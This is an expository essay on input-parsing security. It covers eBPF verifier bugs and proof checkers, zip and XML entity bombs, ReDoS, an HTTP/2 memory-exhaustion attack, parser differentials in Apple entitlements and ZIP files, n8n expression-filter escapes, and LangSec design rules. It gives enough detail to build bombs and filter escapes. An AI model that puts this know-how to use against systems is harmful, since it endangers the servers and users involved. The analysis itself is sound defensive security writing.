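Fuzzers are good at finding crashes, but a verifier that wrongly accepts a program usually gives no sign of it. Sun and Su (2024), in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, expose such errors by using the verifier to check its own conclusions. They run an accepted program, record the values its registers actually contain, add checks based on those values, and submit the program to the verifier again.

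In the table above, C was 1, so the method would add the instruction "if C equals 1, do something forbidden". A sound verifier must treat that branch as possible and reject the new program. A verifier with the AND bug treats C as always 0, so it skips the branch and accepts the program. The bugs Sun and Su found include two that an attacker could use to gain higher privileges. The Linux Plumbers Conference slides *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle* describe a version of the test inside the kernel itself, which developers were discussing by 2025.

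*Finding Correctness Bugs in eBPF Verifier* (2024) presents BVF, a fuzzer that checks programs the verifier has accepted for two kinds of run-time error. It found 11 new vulnerabilities, including six critical errors in the verifier, in code that other fuzzers, including Buzzer, had already tested intensively.

A test that runs only accepted programs can't reveal when the verifier wrongly rejects a safe one. In *eBPF Misbehavior Detection*, Lyu, Dwivedi and colleagues therefore wrote a specification of which programs are safe and compared the verifier's decisions against it. If the specification is right, accepting an unsafe program or rejecting a safe one indicates a bug in the verifier.

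### Proofs supplied with the program

Separate ranges can't record how two values are related, and better arithmetic doesn't remove this limitation. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that writes two blocks of data one after the other into an 800-byte buffer. The first block has length u, between 0 and 800. The second starts at u and has length at most 800 − u, so it ends by byte 800. But the verifier keeps separate ranges for the second block's start and length, both 0 to 800. It adds them, finds that the block could end as late as byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

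An analysis that relates registers to each other could accept the program. For example, the analyser in *Simple and Precise Static Analysis* tracks the differences between pairs of registers. Adding such an analysis to the kernel would make the verifier slower and larger. *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) instead proposes the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), a form of proof-carrying code. When the verifier can't establish a safety condition, it writes a formula stating that the program reaches this point and the condition fails. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove that the formula is contradictory, and the kernel only checks the proof. For the 800-byte buffer, the proof takes 33 steps to show that u and −u cancel.

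Safety depends on the checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C, and not on the solver. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in the checker. For some types of proof step, it accepted any equation the proof supplied. These made up 7.2% of the steps in BCF's own test programs.

Another bug was in a rule for simplifying comparisons. Under the rule, if a is positive, y × a is less than x × a exactly when y is less than x. This holds for ordinary whole numbers but can fail for values in a fixed-size register. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128, which is less than 0 × 2, although 64 is not less than 0. Cai and colleagues used this contradiction to build a 13-step proof that the checker accepted for any formula.

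Proofs in the proof assistant Lean show that their replacement, Keel, accepts only valid proofs, makes no memory errors, and needs time and memory at most proportional to the input's size. On 1,588 program files, Keel gave the same verdicts as BCF's checker, and 1,226 of the files loaded. It also rejected the forged proofs and was 1.3 times faster than BCF's checker inside the kernel. Language models helped write both the code and the Lean proofs, but using an untrusted generator does little harm here because Lean checks every proof.

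Keel still relies on the verifier to produce the correct formula. If an earlier error has given the verifier a false range, the program may be unsafe even when the proof of the resulting formula is valid.

### Restricting who may load programs

Administrators have mostly responded to verifier bugs by limiting access. MITRE's record of the 2020 flaw, *Linux kernel bpf verifier vulnerability*, lists as a workaround a setting that prevents unprivileged users from loading eBPF programs. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-2163* notes that its Enterprise Linux kernel blocks such users by default, so only a privileged user could exploit the pruning bug.

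This gives up much of the verifier's purpose, which was to let the kernel run code from untrusted users. With the setting on, the verifier mainly catches the mistakes of people who already have special permission. It is still a security boundary when an attacker takes over a process or container that holds CAP_BPF, the permission to load eBPF programs. Google's Buzzer team points out this risk in *Lessons from the buzz*, slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference. CAP_BPF alone doesn't give control of the machine, but together with a verifier bug it can.

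## Small files that exhaust memory or time

A computation that is certain to finish can still take too long, which is why the eBPF verifier has an instruction limit. Many data formats have the same problem but no such limit. XML entities, DEFLATE compression and regular expressions are not Turing-complete, and processing them always ends, but they let a sender control how much memory or time the receiver uses. A few hundred bytes can be enough to crash a server.

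### Text that multiplies

XML, a text format for structured data, lets a document define abbreviations called entities in a section at the top, the DOCTYPE. The parser replaces each reference to an entity, such as `&a;`, with the entity's text, which may contain references to other entities. An attack could begin like this:

```
<!ENTITY a "lol">
<!ENTITY b "&a;&a;&a;&a;&a;&a;&a;&a;&a;&a;">
<!ENTITY c "&b;&b;&b;&b;&b;&b;&b;&b;&b;&b;">
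```

Entity b expands to ten copies of "lol" and c to a hundred. If the definitions continue to j, there are nine levels of ten references, and a single `&j;` in the document's body expands to a billion copies, or 3 GB of text. The document itself is smaller than a kilobyte. Programmers call this the billion laughs attack.

XML forbids an entity from referring to itself, directly or through other entities, so the expansion always ends. A checker can also calculate the expanded size beforehand. Each entity here is ten times as long as the previous one, so nine multiplications give 3 billion characters. But a parser that starts expanding without doing this calculation can still run out of memory or time, because each extra line of about 45 bytes makes the output ten times larger.

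A limit on nesting stops this attack but not a simpler one, in which the attacker defines one long entity that contains no others and refers to it many times. A document of about 200 kB can hold an entity of 100,000 letters and 33,000 three-byte references to it, which expand to 3.3 GB. The output grows with the square of the document's size instead of exponentially, so the attacker needs a bigger file.

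Until February 2026, the JavaScript library fast-xml-parser didn't limit how often a document could use an entity. It prevented nesting by rejecting any entity whose text contained an ampersand. OSV's *GHSA-jmr7-xgp7-cmfj* (2026) reports that a document that used a 1,000-letter entity 100 times took 4 to 8 seconds to parse. That is surprisingly slow for 100,000 characters of output. If the reported time is accurate, an output limit of a few megabytes would not have prevented the delay.

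### Archives whose files overlap

Zip archives usually compress files with DEFLATE, which replaces repeated data with instructions to copy earlier output. One instruction copies at most 258 bytes and takes at least two bits. A compressed byte can therefore hold four instructions and produce at most 1,032 bytes.

At that ratio, a 42 kB file produces about 44 MB, which most computers can handle. People who made zip bombs therefore used to put archives inside archives, so that each layer multiplied the output again. The best known, 42.zip, has six layers and expands to 4.5 petabytes (4.5 million GB), but only if a program also unpacks the archives it finds inside. Most programs don't, so they produce only 0.6 MB. A program that does may never finish, because a zip file can contain a copy of itself, as a 440-byte file made by the programmer Russ Cox does.

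*A better zip bomb* (Fifield, 2019) shows how to exceed the 1,032 limit with a single round of unpacking. A zip file ends with a directory that gives the position of each file's header, which is followed by that file's compressed data. Fifield stores one block of highly compressed data, the kernel, and makes many files share it.

The simplest version points every directory entry at the same header. Some programs reject this because the file names in the directory don't match the one in the header. Fifield therefore gives each file its own header and places the headers one after another in front of the kernel. A program reading the first file would then find the second file's header where compressed data should be. To prevent an error, Fifield inserts a five-byte DEFLATE instruction to copy the next 31 bytes unchanged. The program copies the second header into the first file as ordinary content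 and continues until it reaches the kernel. When it later opens the second file, it reads the same 31 bytes as a header.

Each additional file takes up 81 bytes plus its name and adds another full copy of the kernel to the output. The output is largest when about half the archive is headers and half is the kernel. An archive of X bytes then holds roughly X/162 files, each expanding to about 1,032 × X/2 bytes. The total is about 3.2 × X², so doubling the input quadruples the output, as with the long XML entity.

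| Archive | Size | Output after one round | Output with recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.zip | 42 kB | 0.6 MB | 4.5 PB |
| Fifield's small bomb, 250 files | 42 kB | 5.5 GB | 5.5 GB |
| Fifield's large bomb, 65,534 files | 10 MB | 281 TB | 281 TB |
| Fifield's bomb with 64-bit size fields | 46 MB | 4.5 PB | 4.5 PB |

The large bomb comes close to the ordinary zip format's limit of 65,535 files of 4.3 GB each. Fifield reports that even a parser generated from a formal grammar unpacked it. Overlapping files can satisfy a grammar that describes each header and each compressed block correctly. Programs that read an archive once from start to finish are immune, because they can't return to data they have already passed.

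The bomb also affected antivirus software. Böck (2019), in *clamav*, reported that Fifield's examples caused extremely long scans in ClamAV. When ClamAV ran as a background service, the load continued even after the user interrupted the scan.

### Patterns that backtrack

Matching a regular expression can take exponential time, even though the output is only a yes or no. Cox (2007), in *Regular Expression Matching Can Be Simple And Fast*, tested patterns of n optional a's followed by n required ones. For n = 3, the pattern is `a?a?a?aaa` and the text to match is `aaa`.

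Perl, like many other languages, uses a backtracking matcher, which tries one choice at a time and returns to the latest choice when it fails. To match `a?a?a?aaa` against `aaa`, it first lets every optional a take a letter, which leaves none for the required a's. It then skips the third optional a, then the second, and so on. Only skipping all three succeeds, and the matcher tries that last, after seven failures. With n optional and n required a's, there are 2^n combinations, or about 537 million for n = 29, and Perl needed more than a minute for that case in Cox's test.

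Ken Thompson published a method in the 1960s that avoids this. It reads the text once and keeps a list of all positions in the pattern that the matcher could have reached so far. Each position appears on the list only once, even if more than one sequence of choices leads to it. For n = 29, the pattern has 59 positions and the text has 29 letters, so the matcher makes at most 59 × 29 = 1,711 updates.

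Attackers usually control only the text being matched, not the regular expression, but a short text can be enough to make matching very slow. The pattern `^(a+)+$` matches any string of one or more a's, which is one of the simplest regular languages, but it allows the a's to be grouped in many ways. If someone sends 30 a's followed by an exclamation mark, a simple backtracking matcher tries all 2^29 groupings before it gives up. Kirrage, Rathnayake and Thielecke (2013), in *Static Analysis for Regular Expression Denial-of-Service Attacks*, point out that programmers use regular expressions to validate input and detect intrusions, so an attacker may be able to overload the checker itself. They built a tool that finds vulnerable patterns by analysing them in advance.

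Replacing the matcher removes the problem for every pattern. Cox published such a matcher, RE2, with *Regular Expression Article #3* (2010). *On slow regular expressions in golang* (2016) quotes his statement that Go guarantees matching in time proportional to the length of the text. RE2 doesn't support back-references, which Oka's first construction in `find` relied on. Matching time also depends on the length of the pattern, so a service that accepts patterns from strangers still has to limit their size.

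### A bomb in web traffic

In June 2026 a security company published an attack on HTTP/2, a protocol that many browsers use to request web pages. Each request contains headers, such as cookies. To save space, the sender can store a header in a table on the server and then refer to it by an index, usually one byte long. The server then makes a new copy of the header for the request.

An attack from 2016 stored a large header and referred to it thousands of times. In response, server developers limited the total size of decoded headers. Calif's *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* describes a version that stores an almost empty header instead. The decoded text stays tiny, but the server also allocates memory to track each header, about 70 bytes in nginx and Microsoft's IIS.

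Apache and Envoy already limited the number of headers, but neither counted the pieces of a cookie, which HTTP/2 allows a sender to split into many headers. Apache also rebuilt the whole cookie each time a piece arrived and kept the older copies, so memory use grew with the square of the number of pieces. On average, Apache used about 4,000 bytes of memory for each byte the attacker sent.

A server normally frees this memory after answering the request. But an HTTP/2 client can limit how much data the server sends it, and the attacker sets this limit to zero. The server can't finish its answer, so it keeps the memory. The attacker occasionally permits one more byte to keep the connection from timing out. In Calif's demonstration, Apache was holding 32 GB after about 18 seconds.

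The compression scheme's specification limits the memory used by the table, but not by the copies that a server makes from it. Apache's developers fixed the problem by counting the pieces of a cookie, and nginx's developers added a limit of 1,000 headers per request. Calif recommends limiting the number of headers, their total size, and how long a stalled request may stay open.

### Choosing a limit

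The most thorough defence is to ban entity definitions. SOAP, a format for messages between web services, forbids the section of an XML document that defines them. The ban works only if the parser enforces it, and IOActive (2014) showed that one SOAP parser accepted such a section anyway. Some legitimate documents also need entities. According to GNOME's *Better protection against amplification attacks related to XML entities*, the documentation format DITA uses them heavily.

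Depth limits are easy to enforce, but they don't stop the long XML entity or Fifield's archive, which each need only one level. The limits are still necessary against a long chain in which each entity refers once to the one before. The chain may produce no text, but a parser that calls itself for every link can run out of stack space and crash. The XML parser Expat had this flaw until version 2.7.0.

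Limits on output catch both forms of entity expansion. Since 2021, Expat has compared the number of bytes it processes after expansion with the number in the original document. *CVE-2013-0340 "Billion Laughs" fixed in Expat 2.4.0* (Pipping, 2021) credits the idea to Nick Wellnhofer. By default, Expat stops when the output is both larger than 8 MiB and more than 100 times as large as the input. The size threshold allows small documents to use entities heavily, while the ratio prevents exponential growth by limiting larger outputs to a fixed multiple of the input.

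But output is only one of the resources a parser uses. Pipping's *Expat 2.7.2 released, includes security fixes* describes a file of about 250 KiB that made Expat allocate some 800 MiB of memory. Expat's developers added a separate meter for memory in September 2025. A full meter would count every step and every allocation, which would slow the parser somewhat and require the programmer to find every place where it does work.

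After the February report, the maintainers of fast-xml-parser limited the number and total length of expansions, but only for entities that the document defines itself. OSV's *GHSA-8gc5-j5rx-235r* (2026) explains that separate code handled numeric references, such as `&#65;` for the letter A, and did not count them. Expat's meter also had a gap. Pipping (2024) notes in *lib/xmlparse.c* that one way of starting the parser recorded zero bytes of direct input, so Expat had nothing to compare the output with.

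### Where to count

The program that processes the file has to enforce the limit before it allocates memory. A separate filter in front of an unzip program might add up the archive's declared sizes, but Fifield notes that these can be false. The filter and the unzip program may also find different directories in the same archive, and so read different lists of files.

A limit set by the calling program can also take effect too late. Until December 2025, a program could ask urllib3, a Python library for web requests, for 256 bytes of a compressed response, and the library might decompress far more and keep the rest in memory. Version 2.6.0 stops decompressing once it has the amount the program requested. *CVE-2025-66418 & CVE-2025-66471 fixed in urllib3 2.6.0* (Coopersmith, 2025) reproduces the security advisory.

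When data passes through several stages, their expansion limits multiply. Suppose a decompressor allows an expansion of 100 times and passes its output to Expat, which allows another 100. A 10 kB message can then become 1 MB of XML and 100 MB of text, 10,000 times its original size, without exceeding either limit. Expat can't detect this because it measures expansion from the decompressed megabyte. To prevent it, the receiving program has to measure expansion from the bytes that arrived over the network and apply one limit across all stages.

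The same mistake can occur within a single program. A web server may compress a response several times and list the methods in its headers. The download tool curl limited the number of methods, but curl's *HTTP multi-header compression denial of service* (2023) explains that the limit applied to each header separately, so a server could get around it by sending more headers. Curl now accepts five methods in total, and urllib3 adopted the same limit in 2025. This does not directly limit the size of the output, and five rounds of DEFLATE could in theory expand data by a factor of about 10^15.

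fast-xml-parser had a similar flaw in July 2026. Each DOCTYPE set its expansion counters back to zero, according to GitLab's *GHSA-8r6m-32jq-jx6q* (2026), so an attacker could renew the budget by adding another one, much as a program can renew ICU's rewrite limit by calling it again. Valid XML has at most one DOCTYPE, and SecureLayer7's *fast-xml-parser* reports that the corrected parser rejects a document when it reaches a second.

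Fifield recommends that the operating system also limit the parser's time, memory and disk space. These limits cover the whole process, including work that the parser's own counters miss. Calif suggests a memory limit low enough that the operating system kills an overloaded server process before the whole machine slows down. Killing the process also drops any other requests it was handling, so an attacker who keeps sending bombs can still interrupt the service.

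## Safe parts that become unsafe in combination

Security checks, like expansion limits, can fail in combination even when each part works as specified. In a parser differential, the program that checks a file interprets it differently from the program that uses it. In repeated evaluation, one stage treats text as data and a later stage runs it as code. An auditor who examines each part separately may find nothing wrong.

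The condition for avoiding a differential is easy to state. Let G(x) be what the gatekeeper reads in a file x, and C(x) what the consumer reads. The gatekeeper checks that G(x) is safe, but the consumer acts on C(x). The check is reliable if

```
G(x) = C(x)   for every file x that the gatekeeper accepts
```

### Apple's permission lists

Apps for Apple devices carry a list of entitlements, which are permissions to do things the system otherwise forbids. More than a thousand entitlements exist. Developers can sign test versions of their own apps, so Apple gives them a signed profile that lists the few entitlements such an app may have. Before the app starts, a system program called amfid compares the app's list with the profile. Later, the kernel and other system programs check the app's list when the app requests something protected.

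The list was an XML file, and iOS had at least four parsers for it. Siguza (2020), in *Psychic Paper*, showed that amfid's parser and the kernel's disagreed about comments, the passages that an XML parser skips. After the characters that open a comment, amfid's parser moved forward one character too few. It therefore read one hyphen twice, as part of the comment's opening and again as part of its ending. Siguza exploited this with two short sequences of punctuation, followed by the forbidden entitlements:

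| Position in the file | amfid's parser | The kernel's parser |
|---|---|---|
| After the first sequence | Outside a comment | Inside a comment |
| After the second sequence | Inside a comment | Outside a comment |
| At the entitlements | Skips them | Reads them |

So amfid did not reject the app, and the kernel granted it every entitlement on the list, including one that switched off its sandbox.

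XML's grammar accepts the two sequences together as a single comment, although Siguza considered them invalid and wrote that all the parsers parse valid XML the same way. The kernel parsed the file correctly and amfid did not, so a separate test for valid XML would not have stopped the attack.

Siguza used the flaw for more than three years before Apple fixed it in iOS 13.5. The fix added another parser and compares its results with those of the existing ones. If they differ, the system kills the app. This checks that the parsers agree on one file at a time, which is much easier than proving that they agree on every possible file.

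### One library, three routines

From iOS 15 on, Apple stored entitlements in DER, a binary format meant to give each piece of data exactly one encoding, and read them with a single small library. Ivan Fratric of Project Zero reviewed and fuzzed this library, then mistakenly told his colleagues that it had no vulnerabilities. He had reasoned that a single library could not produce a parser differential, an error he explains in Fratric (2023).

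In DER, each item begins with its type and length, and an item can contain others. An entitlement is a sequence that contains a key and a value. Apple's library went through the list of entitlements in at least three places. The routine used to compare the list with the profile used each sequence's length to jump to the next entitlement. The routine used for many of the kernel's later queries and another that checked the list for duplicates ignored that length and looked for the next entitlement right after the value.

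These methods give the same result as long as each sequence contains only a key and a value. Fratric put another entitlement inside a sequence, after the value. The comparison with the profile skipped it, but the kernel's queries found it. The kernel also compared hashes (short fingerprints of the contents) to check that amfid had examined the same file, but this check passed because both had read the same bytes.

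On macOS, Fratric used the flaw to reach a kernel function that even an administrator's program should not have been able to use. He didn't build a complete attack, because the newest versions of macOS and iOS no longer had the flaw. Apple had apparently removed it by accident while reorganizing the code. In December 2022 Apple fixed the older versions and added a check that an entitlement contains nothing besides its key and value.

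### ZIP archives, certificates and polyglots

ZIP parsers disagree far more often. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuzzer that gives the same altered archives to 50 parsers in 19 programming languages and compares what they extract. The paper sorts the disagreements into 14 types, 10 of them previously unknown, and reports at least one type in 1,221 of the 1,225 possible pairs of parsers. It attributes the disagreements to the format's imprecise specification, which allows two compliant parsers to extract different files.

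Most of these pairs are never used together, so the figure isn't a count of vulnerable systems. A disagreement becomes dangerous when one parser checks an archive and another opens it. You et al. demonstrated five such cases. For example, they got attachments past email gateways. They also changed a signed Java archive inside another archive, and it still passed the signature check in Spring Boot, a framework for Java servers. They could even falsify what an Office document appeared to contain, because Office documents are ZIP archives.

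Differentials also affected X.509, the format of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. A certificate authority issues a certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain name. Some authorities read the whole name, but some browsers stopped at the first zero byte. The owner of attacker.com could therefore request a certificate for "bank.com", a zero byte, and then ".attacker.com". The authority read this as a subdomain of attacker.com, while the browser read it as bank.com. *What We Have Here Is Failure to Validate* (Ali, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a 2010 study of certificates was perhaps the first to document a parser differential, although similar bugs are known from 2000.

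A polyglot is a file that is valid in two formats. Image parsers usually start at the first byte, but ZIP parsers traditionally start with the directory at the end, as heise online's *Archive abysses* explains. If someone appends a ZIP archive to a picture, the resulting file can be valid as both. An upload filter that admits only pictures and a program that expects an archive would then both be right to accept it. Comparing image parsers with one another wouldn't reveal the problem, because they all interpret the file the same way. A website can normally remove the appended archive by decoding each picture and saving it again.

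### Text that a later stage runs

Repeated evaluation can happen even if every stage reads its input correctly. Suppose a program fills in a web page by evaluating whatever stands between double braces, and the page's author has written `Hello {{name}}`. The program makes two passes over the page:

| What the visitor enters as a name | After the first pass | After the second pass |
|---|---|---|
| `Ada` | `Hello Ada` | `Hello Ada` |
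| `{{2+3}}` | `Hello {{2+3}}` | `Hello 5` |

The first pass correctly inserts the visitor's text without running it. The second pass evaluates every expression on the page, as intended, including the one in the visitor's text, because nothing marks it as the visitor's instead of the author's. A second pass is harmless only if evaluating a finished page never changes it.

In *Weird Machine Compositors*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) found flaws of this kind in n8n, a platform companies use to link online services into automatic workflows. They work for Pillar Security, a vendor that benefits if companies worry about such platforms, but n8n's developers confirmed the flaws and fixed them.

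An n8n workflow can include a public form that needs no login, and a later page of the form can thank visitors by name. One function put the visitor's entry into the page, and another then searched the finished page, including that entry, for expressions and evaluated them. Cohen and Fogel call the general pattern "trust laundering", in which each stage trusts its input as much as its own data, so a stranger's text becomes trusted as it passes through the workflow.

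Their opening scenario is an attack through a company's ordinary contact form. NVD's *CVE-2026-27493 Detail* describes a much rarer situation, in which the field also had to begin with an equals sign. A form's designer had no practical reason to add one and would probably notice it. The attacker's expression could read only the data n8n makes available to expressions, unless the attacker could also escape n8n's expression filter. This description came through GitHub and links to n8n's own advisory, so it may reflect the vendor's view, but its severity score is still 9.5 out of 10.

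### Repairs to n8n's filter

n8n stores passwords and keys for every service it connects to, and it evaluated expressions in the same process that could decrypt those credentials. Anyone who could edit a workflow and get past the filter could therefore take all of them.

n8n's expressions are written in JavaScript. The filter parses each one into a syntax tree, in which nodes represent function calls, sums, conditions and so on. Some bare names would give an expression access to the running server program, so the filter replaces every such name with a lookup in a restricted table. How it does this depends on the type of node that contains the name. The code handled 25 node types, while ESTree, the specification that Cohen and Fogel used for comparison, defines 72. In a node of any other type, the filter left the name as it was. The programmers' own type checker considered the list complete,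 because the library that defines the node types had left one of them out of the relevant groups.

On 21 December 2025 Cohen and Fogel reported an expression that escaped the filter by combining template strings, a compact function syntax and the JavaScript engine's error reports. n8n released a fix within 48 hours. On 24 December they reported another escape, which used an ordinary function call to change how built-in objects behave. n8n responded in January with version 2.4.0, which contained nine security fixes.

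On 7 February 2026 Cohen and Fogel bypassed all nine fixes with one expression. It placed a forbidden name inside spread syntax, which copies an object's contents and was one of the 47 unhandled node types. They describe the fixes as checks on running expressions, whereas this name had already escaped when n8n compiled the expression. On 25 February n8n's developers added the missing node type and blocked four dangerous names outright. They also removed the second pass from the forms.

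Other researchers were finding flaws at the same time. Cohen and Fogel count at least six found in three months by at least four teams. GCVE's *CVE-2025-68613* includes a finding by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that attackers have exploited one of them. NVD's *CVE-2026-65591 Detail* describes another bypass, found after the February repairs, that let a workflow's author run code on the server.

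### Whether a blocklist can be repaired

Cohen and Fogel conclude that blocklists, which forbid known dangers and allow everything else, are "unfixable" as a defence for such languages, and they cite the three escapes as proof. Their best argument is that JavaScript keeps gaining new syntax, and a filter that ignores unknown node types lets each addition through. The bypasses reported since then fit their prediction.

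Three escapes from one filter, or even ten, don't prove that every filter can be escaped. The argument from new syntax applies only to filters that accept node types they don't recognize. If n8n's code had rejected every expression with an unhandled node type, its list of 25 would have been an allowlist, which permits only what it names. The escape through spread syntax would then have failed, as would attacks that use syntax added to JavaScript later.

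The escape of 24 December might still have worked, because function calls are among the 25 node types that the filter handles. Handling all 72 would not have stopped it either. The share of node types handled, here 35%, is therefore a poor measure of a filter's safety, although Cohen and Fogel make it their main one. They themselves rate 31 of the 47 unhandled types as low risk. They write that nobody has tested 46 of the 47 individually, but elsewhere in the paper they say they used a language model to generate test expressions for every unhandled type and tried each one.

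Cohen and Fogel's comparisons with other products are also mixed. Java's Security Manager checked permissions and did not filter syntax. They cite expr-eval, a JavaScript library for evaluating formulas safely, as evidence that blocklists fail, but their own table classes it as an "allowlist evaluator". Apple's profiles were allowlists too, and on two occasions attackers could get past them because the check missed some entitlements.

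Rice's theorem still allows a filter that blocks every harmful expression but also rejects some harmless ones. A filter that strict is hard for n8n to introduce, because its customers expect their existing workflows to keep running.

### Allowlists, single evaluation and isolation

Cohen and Fogel still recommend allowlists, and the case for them doesn't depend on proving that blocklists must fail. A mistake in an allowlist usually blocks something useful, and a user complains, whereas a mistake in a blocklist admits something dangerous, and perhaps only an attacker notices. Ali and colleagues describe a Thales communications module that refused requests for certain file paths. An attacker could write a forbidden path with two slashes instead of one. The check found no match, and the module then ignored the extra slash and opened the file. A check that accepted only correctly written, permitted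 paths would have refused the request.

An allowlist of node types can still permit a harmful combination. Workflow authors need to read object properties and call functions, so the list must allow both, and in JavaScript those two operations can give an expression access to a great deal. The list would also have to specify which properties and functions an expression may use. It helps only if the gatekeeper interprets each expression the same way the consumer does.

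Evaluating text only once removes the flaw in the forms. n8n lost no features when it deleted the second pass, because the first had already evaluated every expression the designer intended. But this doesn't stop a workflow's author from attacking the filter directly. Single evaluation is also hard to enforce across a whole workflow, since the output of an n8n expression may go to a browser, a database or another service that interprets text in its own way.

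Isolation limits the damage if the filter fails. Cohen and Fogel want platforms to evaluate expressions without access to the credentials, preferably in a separate process. Zapier, a competitor of n8n, runs its customers' code in isolated environments on Amazon's servers. In 2022 a researcher found that users of the same account shared one environment and could interfere with each other's code. The isolation itself had not been broken, and Zapier fixed the problem by giving each user a separate environment.

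n8n had moved the JavaScript in its Code nodes, where users write longer programs, to a separate process in an earlier release, as described in n8n's *Task Runners for Code node*. Expressions stayed in the main process, and Cohen and Fogel criticize n8n for still relying on the patched filter in March 2026. n8n's developers were already building an isolated replacement. Since version 2.35.0, n8n's server has by default run expressions in a V8 isolate, which has its own JavaScript memory. This is weaker than a separate process, because a memory error in V8 could still expose the rest of the program. Administrators can also switch back to the old engine, which n8n plans to deprecate.

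The code that prepares an expression for isolation needs protection too. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86083* (2026) describes how an expression could escape the old engine, a flaw n8n fixed in September. When n8n generated code, it used a shared function to turn text into a harmless quoted string. An expression could replace that function, and n8n would then compile an attacker's text as code. The record lists a file from the new isolated runtime among the affected parts.

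Perfectly isolating an expression doesn't make its result safe to use. If an expression supplies the recipient of an email, it can return an attacker's address without leaving its sandbox, and n8n will send the message there using the company's credentials.

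## Designs that recognize input fully before using it

Where n8n's developers used a blocklist, programmers who follow LangSec define the inputs they want and reject the rest. Between 2011 and 2016 Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed this idea into a set of rules:

1. Define valid input with a grammar. Without one, nobody can say whether a parser is correct.
2. Keep the grammar regular if possible, and never stronger than deterministic context-free. A simple machine can then recognize the input, and it stays possible in principle to decide whether two parsers accept the same language.
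3. Recognize the whole input before acting on any of it. A program that finds an error halfway through has already acted on the first half.
4. Reject invalid input instead of repairing it, because two programs may repair it differently.
5. Use equivalent parsers wherever two programs read the same data.

Sassaman and colleagues also treat computing power as a privilege, like permission to write files. If a parser has more computing power than its format requires, an attacker who gains control of the parser can use the excess.

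### A message with a false length

Suppose a server receives messages and sends back the payload of each one. A message consists of a one-byte type, a two-byte payload length and the payload. A message with the payload HELLO is eight bytes long, and its length field contains 5. An attacker sends the same message but changes the length field to 500.

| Part of the message | Server that checks as it goes | Server that recognizes first |
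|---|---|---|
| Type: 1 | Known type, so it continues | Known type, so it continues |
| Length: 500 | Below the limit of 1,000, so it reserves 500 bytes | 500 bytes should follow but only 5 do, so it rejects the message |
| Payload: HELLO | Copies 500 bytes, starting at H | |
| Reply | Sends HELLO and 495 bytes of other memory | |

Both of the first server's checks are reasonable, but neither compares the length with the number of bytes that arrived. In *Shotgun parsers in the cross-hairs*, Bratus and Patterson (2012) use the term "shotgun parser" for code that mixes checking with processing. At a given line, a reader can't easily tell which properties of the input such code has already established.

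Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in 2014, was a mistake of this kind. Anantharaman, Kothari and colleagues explain in *Mismorphism* that the message included its total length and the length of its payload, and OpenSSL didn't check that the two were consistent. This let attackers read up to 64 kB of a server's memory at a time.

With Hammer, a library for building parsers, the check takes one line, which TCIPG (2015), a research group on power-grid security, gives in its slides:

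```
h_length_value(h_uint16(), payload_byte)
```

A grammar rule for a length-prefixed message can read a 16-bit number n and then n payload bytes, failing if fewer than n bytes remain. This check doesn't catch a length that is too small. If the payload is HELLO and the attacker gives its length as 2, the rule accepts HE and leaves LLO, which other code might read as the start of a new message. The grammar therefore also has to require the message to end after the payload.

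*The Bugs We Have to Kill* (Bratus, Patterson and Shubina, 2015) describes a parser as a constructor that turns strings into typed objects. After recognizing a message, the parser passes on an object that contains exactly five bytes, and later code doesn't have to repeat the checks. The paper quotes James Morris, who wrote in 1973 that checking before every operation would often take more computation than the useful work.

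In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues (2016) examined 47 OpenSSL vulnerabilities from January 2015 to June 2016 and estimated that these rules would have prevented 35. Of those, they attributed 13 mostly to scattered checking and 11 to processing invalid input. Most of the 12 that the rules would not have prevented involved cryptography or concurrency. The estimate is probably too high, because the researchers advocate the method and were judging bugs they already knew about. It still suggests that the main weakness of OpenSSL, a cryptography library, was in how it read messages.

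### The robustness principle

Rule 4 contradicts some of the best-known advice about the internet. Jon Postel, who edited the early specifications of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, told programmers to "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others." Following this advice helped programs by different authors work together when the specifications were unclear.

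If one popular program accepts a mistake in its input, senders have no reason to correct it, and every other program has to accept it too. Sassaman and colleagues mention web servers that implemented an encryption protocol incorrectly so that they would work with Internet Explorer.

Repairing input can also create the danger it was meant to remove. A filter that deletes `<script>` from a web page turns `<scr<script>ipt>` into `<script>`. Momot and colleagues blame repair for much of the trouble with PDF and Flash. A virus scanner can't determine whether a damaged file is harmless unless it can predict how the viewer will repair it.

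Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, propose replacing "liberal" with "definite" in Postel's principle. They present this as a strict reading of the principle, not a rejection. Under Postel's 1980 specification, programs should overlook technical errors only where the meaning is still clear, and under a 1989 standard that repeats the principle, programmers should assume that the network is full of malevolent senders. A contributor to a Unix history mailing list, who signs as John, reports that people who knew Postel say he meant programs to be liberal where a specification is ambiguous, not to accept garbage. Even on this reading, much of the problem remains, because two programs can choose different reasonable meanings for the same ambiguous file, as ZIP parsers do.

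Eric Allman argued for a middle ground in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (2011). Sassaman and colleagues accept such moderation for simple formats. The 1989 standard gives the example of a program that knows four error codes and receives a fifth. The program can record the unknown code and continue, because the code has a fixed length and doesn't affect how the program reads the rest of the message.

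Strictness has drawbacks. Options in IPv4 packets crashed many systems in the 1990s, and firewalls now often drop packets that contain them. Bratus and colleagues welcome this as a move to a simpler language, and report that some networks also drop up to 40% of certain packets with IPv6 extension headers. But an engineer with a legitimate use for one of those extensions can't rely on it.

If many senders make the same mistake, Momot and colleagues recommend adding it to the specification with a defined meaning. The current HTML standard does this on a large scale. Millions of web pages contain errors, and a browser that rejected them would lose its users, so the standard specifies which tree a browser must build from any input, however broken. Browsers can therefore accept bad pages and still build the same tree from them. The resulting parsing procedure is long and complicated, unlike the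 small grammars that LangSec's advocates prefer.

### Why stop at deterministic grammars?

Deciding whether two context-free grammars generate the same strings is impossible in general, and the proof goes back to the halting problem.

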